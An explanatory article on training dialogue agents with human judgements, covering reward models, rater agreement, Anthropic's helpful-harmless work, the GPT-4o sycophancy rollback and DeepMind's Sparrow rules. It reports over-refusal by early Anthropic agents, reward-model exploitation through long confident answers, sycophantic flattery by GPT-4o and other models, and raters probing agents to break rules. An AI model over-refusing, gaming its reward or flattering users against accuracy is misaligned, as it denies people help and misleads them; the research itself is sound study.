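# Rule-violation judgements and preference ratings in training dialogue agents

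## How human judgements train a dialogue agent

A dialogue agent is a language model that converses with a user by answering questions, responding to earlier remarks and declining some requests. It starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

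For much of this further training, developers pay people, known as raters or annotators, to judge the model's replies. They then use these judgements to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most often the rater says which of two or more replies is better overall, without giving a reason. This is called a preference rating. Developers can also ask for narrower, targeted judgements, such as whether the agent broke one written rule (a rule judgement) or which sentence contains a mistake (a marked error). Preference ratings and targeted judgements each contain information that the other lacks.

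### Why a program cannot score a conversation

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher numbers. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Conversation has no such check. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's agent Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that for many deployed systems "there is no program that computes the system's objective". A list of banned words, for example, would flag a history lesson about a massacre and pass a politely worded insult, and no list can determine whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2*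 that rule-based rewards suit answers that a program can verify but often miss human preferences, which are complex and sometimes conflict.

People can judge a reply without being able to write down their criteria. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, so raters can usefully judge replies they could not have written. But Glaese and colleagues warn that human supervision works only if the raters are well informed and motivated and the set-up can withstand their errors.

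### The training loop

The usual method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Before the loop begins, developers train the base model on thousands of example conversations so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for this step and a little over 30,000 prompts for each of the two later stages.

Each round of training starts with sampling replies from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so its replies to the same prompt can differ. Raters see two or more of these replies side by side and pick the best. Some interfaces offer a scale, for instance eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. The replies should come from the current model or a closely related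 one, because models differ in the kinds of replies they produce, and judgements of one model's replies transfer less well to another.

Raters cannot score every reply used in reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model to predict the raters' judgements. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a next token. The agent then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually applies to the whole reply, so a 300-word answer with one bad sentence gets a single number that doesn't identify the sentence. Developers can also use the reward model for reranking, in which they sample several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. Reranking requires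 no further training of the agent.

Because the reward model only approximates the raters, hard optimisation finds its flaws. Lambert describes agents that learned to write long, confident answers which scored well and helped no more than before, and agents that repeated rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training had made those tokens valuable. The standard defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The agent, written $\pi$, maximises

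$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take each reply that the agent now produces, divide its present probability by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average. Suppose a reply had a probability of 0.02 at the start and now has 0.10. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.61. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the weight that Glaese and colleagues used, the penalty takes about 0.32 off the reward for that reply. A larger $\beta$ holds the agent closer to its origin, and a smaller one gives it more room to chase reward. The penalty slows the exploitation of the reward model and does not end it, and Lambert considers some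 over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is itself a learned model.

The improved agent makes different mistakes from its predecessor, so the developers ask raters to judge its replies too. They then train the reward model on the old and new judgements together.

### From verdicts to scores

A preference rating says which reply won, while the algorithm needs a number for each. Most developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

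$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first reply 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and $e^{-0.8}$ is 0.449, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first reply is 1/1.449, or 69%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%.

Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the rater chose the first reply, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and the correction to the scores is larger. This loss still works well. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models with it alone, and the best beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. The gains came from better preference data.

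The predicted chance that a rater will prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give 69%, just as 1.2 and 0.4 do, so a score of 1.2 does not mean the reply is good. Even when two answers to a question are both dangerous, one is still preferred. DeepMind's researchers reduced this problem by letting raters mark every option as bad, and training then pushed the scores of those replies below zero.

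Rule judgements train a different model, called a rule reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and outputs the probability $p$ that the agent broke the rule. Each training example contains a conversation, a rule and a rater's judgement of whether the agent broke it. The loss is $-\ln p$ if the rater found a violation and $-\ln(1-p)$ if not. When $p$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the rater found a violation and 1.61 if not. The calculation doesn't involve a second reply, so $p$ can be interpreted without comparing replies. If the model is well calibrated, the agent broke the rule in four out of five conversations given a $p$ of 0.8.

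### One exchange, three records

In an invented example, a user writes that a headache has lasted since morning and asks what would help. The first reply explains that tiredness and too little water are common causes, claims that ibuprofen is a form of paracetamol, and tells the user to take 400 milligrams now and again in six hours. The second reply refuses to discuss headaches and suggests seeing a doctor. A rater who wants an answer will probably find the first reply more useful.

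The preference rating then records only that the rater preferred the first reply to the second. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such comparisons. It may attribute the preference to the explanation of causes, the dose, the length, or the confident tone. If raters keep preferring replies with doses, the agent will learn to give doses. The agent is also rewarded for the false statement about ibuprofen, which is a different drug from paracetamol.

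For a rule judgement, the rater reads a rule and decides whether the agent followed it. One of Sparrow's rules includes the words "do not offer medical advice; instead suggest asking a doctor", but allows general discussion of medicine. The first reply breaks this rule and the second does not. The judgement records this violation, which the preference rating did not show. It does not record that the first reply was more useful, and it does not cover the ibuprofen error, which falls under another rule. An agent trained only on rule judgements could satisfy all of them by declining every request, so it might not help users at all. Glaese and colleagues note that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" would be perfectly harmless but not very useful.

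Marking an error shows where a reply is wrong. Here the rater would highlight the second sentence of the first reply and label it false. Training can then lower the reward for that sentence without penalizing the accurate one before it. The mark does not rank the replies, and a rater looking only for factual errors would pass over the dose. Marking errors also demands more of the rater, who must check each sentence and know, or look up, what ibuprofen is. Lambert judges that feedback this detailed gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

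A developer who has both a preference model and a rule model can add their outputs. If the medical advice keeps its preference score of 1.2 and the rule model gives it a 0.10 chance of following the medical rule, its total is 1.30. The refusal, with 0.4 for preference and 0.95 for the rule, totals 1.35 and wins narrowly. If the developer halves the weight of the rule, the totals become 1.25 and 0.875, and the medical advice wins. Usefulness and caution still conflict when they are judged separately, but the developer settles the conflict with an adjustable weight, instead of the rater settling it in a single choice. Separate judgements also favour a reply that does well on both. An answer that explains the common causes, gives no dose and suggests a pharmacist might score 1.0 for preference and 0.95 for the rule, and its total of 1.95 would beat both of the others.

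### Agreement between raters, and between raters and models

All this assumes that raters would give similar verdicts on the same conversation. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters match. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 conversations against one rule:

| | Rater B: broken | Rater B: followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: broken | 10 | 5 | 15 |
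| Rater A: followed | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But both answer "followed" most of the time, so they would often match even if neither had read the conversations. Two people who answered "broken" at random in 15% of cases would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 of them, or 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

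$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}=0.61.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The raters above disagree on 10% of conversations. Of their 200 verdicts, 30 are "broken", and two verdicts drawn at random differ 25.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, again 0.61. Kappa in its basic form requires the same two raters to judge every item, but alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. This makes it suitable for paid online work, where different people judge different conversations.

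Agreement between raters can look much weaker after correcting for chance. When Sparrow's raters chose the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, but alpha was 0.44. Glaese and colleagues call this fairly low, and they cite earlier work in which preferences with low agreement still trained better models. Although random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, consistent differences of opinion remain, and a model trained on the pooled ratings will lean towards the larger group's preferences.

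Developers also need to know how well a rule reward model reproduces the raters' verdicts. Accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. If raters mark 15 of 100 conversations as violations, a model that always predicts "followed" is right 85 times. The usual alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen conversation that raters marked as a violation than to a randomly chosen one that they did not, with ties counting half. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean conversations score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "broken" and "followed",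 but it doesn't measure whether a stated probability of 0.8 is accurate. It also can't be used to detect the raters' own mistakes, because their verdicts are the standard.

### Human ratings beside other signals

Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a language model under a cent. He describes the human data as noisy but with little bias, and the model's as consistent but more biased. Large developers now use both. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA first trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, then used collections of human preferences together with a language model that compares every pair of sampled replies. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division, with an override that resembles a rule judgement and gives zero reward to any reply with fabricated citations or overconfident claims.

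*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, gives the clearest reasons for mixing methods. Automatic rules are precise but can assess only what a fixed rule can express. Reward models that output a bare score are consistent and take little compute to run, but the agent can exploit superficial patterns in them. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit in this way, but their verdicts vary more. Zhipu AI combined all three, and also had human experts write replies for the model to learn from, because training on model-written text alone had tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

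## Overall preference ratings in Anthropic's 2022 assistant and the 2025 GPT-4o update

If developers ask raters only which reply is better, they don't have to list the qualities of a good reply, and raters can reward qualities that no list would have included. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach at Anthropic. The agent improved a great deal, but at one stage it also became evasive, and later research found that the raters' choices had slightly favoured replies that agreed with the user. In 2025 OpenAI added another kind of overall rating, clicks from users, to the training of its GPT-4o model, and then withdrew the resulting update.

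### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Raters held written conversations with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns they saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In helpfulness conversations they asked for help with anything that text alone could handle, such as editing a document or discussing a plan, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other conversations, which Anthropic calls red-teaming, they tried to provoke abusive language or get help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. In training, the other reply counted as the better one. Choosing the more harmful reply let raters pursue a weakness as far as it went, which suited Anthropic's separate research on harmful behaviour.

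Bai and colleagues largely let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe values, and they hoped that a varied crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. In the instructions for helpfulness conversations, they did tell raters that lying isn't helpful, that the model invented websites and statistics, and that it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In an example about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, they called a reply of $317 terrible, because the model had no way of knowing the price, and approved of one that admitted this and guessed at a few hundred dollars. Raters therefore had several rules in mind, but they could not record on the form which rule, if any, had decided a choice. They did record how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded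 the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

The data came in three batches. The first came from the starting model and had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from adversarial probing. The second had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from adversarial probing. For this batch, an early reward model selected the replies, usually from 16 samples. The third had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week. In total, there were 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from adversarial probing, with roughly four comparisons per conversation.

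Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters was poor. They made the same choice in 63% of about 320 comparisons. Chance alone would give 50%, so the kappa is only about 0.26. The researchers had selected raters for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, rather than for agreement, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They tried having raters review one another's conversations, but raters who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder. Such disagreements are also hard to investigate when raters record only which reply they prefer. A disagreement between a rater who prefers warmth and one who prefers precision looks the same in the data as one between a careful rater and a careless one.

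### What the comparisons achieved

Despite this much noise, training on the ratings produced agents that raters clearly preferred to the original model. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better reply 86% of the time. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. Raters also preferred the final agent's replies to those of professional writers in 56% or 57% of cases (the paper gives both figures). Bai and colleagues urge caution about that result because the writers had mostly posed easy questions. The training also improved the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but lowered those of much smaller models.

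One experiment tested the effect of the comparisons' quality while holding their number constant. The researchers trained two agents on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only the first batch and the other drawing evenly on all three batches. Raters preferred the second agent, so fresh comparisons of better replies improved the agent more than the same number of old ones. The fresh comparisons were also harder for the reward model to predict, and its accuracy fell from 74% on the first batch to 67% on the third.

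Bai and colleagues did not train a matching agent on rule judgements for comparison, so their results can't show what those judgements would have added. The next section describes a comparison of this kind from DeepMind's work on Sparrow.

### The conflict between helpful and harmless

The two sets of comparisons conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. In the bank robbery example, the more complete and practical answer is also the more dangerous. Training on a mixture of both sets solved much of the problem, especially in large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in the largest model.

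The conflict returned during reinforcement learning. Many early agents gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to achieve than helpfulness. An agent can score well on almost any hostile prompt just by recognising it as hostile and replying "I can't answer that", while being helpful takes far more skill. The agents' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the data while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. This led to over-refusal, in which the agents declined requests they should have answered.

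Collecting the worse reply contributed to this evasiveness. Each choice made the conversation more harmful, so after the first turn the data contained few good responses to a bad request. The researchers wanted an agent that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". The agent could not learn this from comparisons between two bad replies. In early trials the researchers had asked for the less harmful reply instead, but some raters found it confusing to provoke the model and reward its restraint at the same time. The researchers reduced the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised others to collect the better reply.

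Much of the evasiveness therefore came from how Anthropic collected its preferences, so it is not evidence against preference ratings in general. Asking about help and harm in separate conversations was a step towards targeted judgement, but a choice of the "more harmful" reply does not record what the harm was or whether a refusal would have been justified. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic soon replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with feedback from a language model, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

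### Searching the ratings for reasons

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons, and its researchers later used them to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The raters had not given reasons for their choices, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to infer them. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or more consistent with the user's stated beliefs. They coded each answer as +1 or −1, or as 0 for a tie.

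They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and puts the weighted sum where the Bradley-Terry formula has the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the answer for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. If two replies differ only on one feature with a weight of 0.24, the probability is 56%. This small model predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on pairs it had not seen, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The 23 named qualities could therefore account for much of what the reward model had learned, but only across thousands of choices, and they don't explain why a given rater chose a given reply.

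No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, so raters were not generally choosing flattery over truth. Agreement and truthfulness conflict when the user is wrong, because they then favour different replies.

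Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether human raters and a reward model favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They made the test deliberately hard by choosing the most persuasive of 4,096 sampled replies that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and model judgements of harmlessness, scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases. Human raters, who had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken belief, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

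When the researchers used this reward model to rerank up to 32 replies, the agent repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, it came to repeat them more often and to tailor its feedback on a text more closely to whether the user liked the text. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preferences were not its only source.

The most useful result for the design of ratings is that the best-scoring replies were consistently less sycophantic when the researchers put an explicit request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, before the reward model scored the reply. The reward model had not been retrained, so it had evidently already learned something about truthfulness from its training data, which it used only partly when judging in general which reply was better.

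### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

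The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

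A signal can lose influence in this way even if it doesn't change. In an invented example, a frank reply to a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the existing reward and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66, if thumbs data make up a fifth of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, if they make up half.

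ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ from the comparisons Anthropic paid for. Anthropic's raters saw two replies to the same message, had instructions about honesty, and gave a verdict at every turn. A ChatGPT user sees one reply, has no instructions, and usually leaves no rating. The reply may also be about the user's own poem, marriage or plan. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked the reply, but not whether a franker one would have served them better, since there is no second reply to compare. OpenAI still considers the data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

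OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard tests generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test and trial results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

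OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related behaviour, but none of this produced a number that it could weigh against the favourable user data.

Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try some models first with volunteers, and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would change how it used feedback in order to favour long-term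 satisfaction. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The episode provides stronger evidence about OpenAI's checks than about what caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from a version of the update without the thumbs signal. It said the primary reward had restrained flattery but did not say what that reward consisted of. The case is therefore evidence against one use of user clicks, but provides little evidence about comparisons by paid raters.

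### Whether preference training still produces flattery

Work from 2026 explains how a slight leaning in the ratings can become a strong habit, and also finds that it often doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an agent that has fully optimised its reward under the KL penalty. Such an agent gives each reply its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, every reply that agrees has one score, and every reply that corrects the user has another. Then

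$$\text{new odds of agreeing}=\text{old odds}\times e^{(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}.$$

If raters prefer agreement by 56% to 44%, the size of the largest effect in Sharma's regression, the score difference under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.24. With $\beta$ at 0.2, this raises the odds of agreeing by a factor of about 3.3. An agent that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then do so about 46% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3%, so a model that already reliably states the facts is mostly protected. If raters value truthfulness enough to cancel the advantage of agreement, nothing changes. However, real rewards vary from reply to reply, and a few very high-scoring sycophantic replies can reverse the result under strong optimisation.

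In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted the agent's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They derived a penalty on agreement that is the smallest correction to the reward that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Applying it requires a targeted judgement of whether a reply endorses the user's false belief.

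Some groups of raters favour agreement more than others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models), and Community Alignment (ratings from people in five countries). For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

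| User's claim | Anthropic helpfulness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Margins in percentage points.*

In Anthropic's data, agreeing with the user helped a reply most where agreement was often appropriate, and much less where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters, ordinary users choosing what they liked, strongly preferred agreement when the user was wrong about such matters. This fits OpenAI's experience with user feedback, although the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who is asked, what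 they see and what they are told to judge.

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be kindness. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in personal advice, examined 1,404 requests for advice in three other preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this scoring for treating warmth as evidence of sycophancy. It reports that replies written coldly enough to pass all three of *ELEPHANT*'s automated scorers mostly failed *FIGS*'s own test of appropriate validation.

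The most direct evidence on training comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). They tested three small open models just before and just after each learned from preferences, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. All three models were trained directly on pairs of replies at this stage, without a separate reward model.

| Behaviour tested | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
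|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters in personal advice (ELEPHANT) | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

*Sycophancy scores in percent, before and after preference training.*

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had been trained on example conversations. This shifts much of the responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the examples, but it does not rule out an effect of preference ratings. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the examples, so some of the flattery may have come indirectly from ratings. Yang and colleagues also note that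 their models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, may not represent larger ones.

Specifying which quality to judge does not by itself prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model against written criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

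## Sparrow: collecting rule violations and training on them

DeepMind introduced Sparrow in September 2022, five months after Anthropic described its assistant. Anthropic had asked raters which reply was more harmful and largely let them decide what "harmful" meant. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow and asked raters whether it had broken them, one rule at a time. They collected preference ratings in a separate task and trained Sparrow on both kinds of judgement.

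Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. At first, only a prompt turned Chinchilla into a dialogue agent. According to *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the prompt described a respectful, polite assistant that could search Google, then gave an example conversation. This prompted model was later the baseline for the trained agent. Sparrow could search the web before replying and show the user an extract from the result, which also gave raters some evidence to judge by.

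### The 23 rules

Some of the rules concern ordinary competence, such as staying on topic and avoiding repetition. Others forbid misinformation, stereotypes, threats and insults, or restrict medical and legal advice. A further group limits what the agent may claim about itself, so it must not pretend to be human or profess opinions or preferences. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) includes a conversation in which a user asks about the International Space Station and then whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow replies that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere, as the rule on human identity requires.

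To write the rules, the researchers studied published work on the harms of language models and consulted experts. DeepMind called these rules preliminary and said that a better set would need input from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists, users and the groups that the rules affect. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind's own researchers obviously could not be the only people deciding the rules.

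Each rule is a sentence or two long, short enough for a rater to remember during a conversation and to include in a model's input. Because the rules are so short, raters have to judge the hard cases themselves. Under the medical rule, a statement that most adults take 400 milligrams of ibuprofen could count as forbidden advice or as permitted general discussion. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, told VentureBeat that a rule can be right in most cases and still miss rare, sensitive ones, and that people differ over what is offensive. He preferred rules that a system learns and adjusts by itself. Irving instead expected to add many more written rules, probably in a hierarchy with general rules at the top and detailed guidance on particular cases below.

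### LaMDA's earlier safety labels

DeepMind's sister company Google had already asked raters about separate safety rules, but had used the answers differently. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters and set three safety objectives for them. The models should avoid creating risks of harm, treating people unjustly, and spreading harmful misinformation or opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement. The researchers listed 22 kinds of content under these objectives, including financial advice, slurs and statements for or against a political party.

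People then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, each five to ten exchanges long. Some were about anything the person liked, some were about sensitive topics, and in some the person tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Three other raters read each reply and marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it violated each objective.

Thoppilan and colleagues merged all these answers into one safety label, which was 1 if at least two of the three raters had marked "no" for every objective, and 0 otherwise. LaMDA learned to predict this label. To answer a user, it sampled several replies, discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were.

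A reply containing a slur and one recommending a stock therefore received the same label, and the model had to learn from examples alone what they had in common. Google could not relax the policy on financial advice without merging the labels again and retraining. Merging could also hide disagreement. If one rater saw a risk of harm, another saw misinformation and the third saw nothing wrong, each objective still had at least two "no" votes, so the reply counted as safe even though two of the three raters had objected to it.

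Thoppilan and colleagues still found that fine-tuning on the labelled data improved safety significantly, while making the model larger did little by itself. DeepMind's main change was to keep the rules separate when training the model that judged replies.

### Probing one rule at a time

In DeepMind's adversarial probing task, a rater saw one rule and tried to steer a conversation so that the agent would break it. The same rater then judged on a five-point scale whether the agent had broken it, so every conversation produced a complete training example for the rule reward model.

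One rule forbids the agent from claiming a human identity. If a rater asks "Are you human?", the agent will probably correctly say no. A more patient rater might chat about childhood holidays and then ask where the agent used to go. If the agent describes a beach in Cornwall, it has broken the rule, and the researchers have an example they might never have thought to write themselves.

Assigning the rule also let DeepMind decide how many conversations to collect for each one. LaMDA's adversarial participants could try to elicit any kind of unsafe reply, and people with that freedom may keep using whatever works. When they objected to a reply, they could choose a reason from a short list, such as "misinformation" or "unfair bias", and add notes, but both were optional. The next section describes DeepMind's experiment testing whether a specific rule is a better target than a general instruction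 to find harm.

Because the same person probed the agent and judged the result, nobody else had to read the conversation, and the judge knew what each question was meant to achieve. But someone who has tried to make an agent break a rule is not a neutral judge of whether it did. Google's use of three outside readers gave some protection against this. DeepMind's form could also miss violations of rules other than the one being tested. If the agent gave medical advice while a rater was probing for insults, the verdict on insults did not record it.

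### The preference task

In the preference task, raters talked to the agent naturally. They saw several possible replies to the same message, some with evidence from the web and some without, and chose the best. From these choices, the preference reward model could learn when a search was worthwhile. Raters also said whether a reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

It makes sense to keep this task apart from probing, because someone trying to extract an insult rarely has a question that needs answering, so hostile conversations contain little information about usefulness. Anthropic had separated its conversations into two kinds for a similar reason, but it asked raters to compare responses in both.

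DeepMind collected 14,576 probing dialogues and about 50,000 new comparisons. Anthropic's 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from roughly 11,000 conversations, at about four comparisons each, so the two companies collected similar amounts of adversarial dialogue. Anthropic's raters chose between replies several times per conversation without stating reasons, while DeepMind's gave one verdict per probing dialogue on whether a named rule had been broken.

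### Who the raters were, and what the work did to them

DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom and had university degrees. Before starting, they worked through tutorials and had to pass comprehension checks. Google had earlier tried out its labelling task on ten people and had four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning judge 100 conversations as a reference for checking its raters' work.

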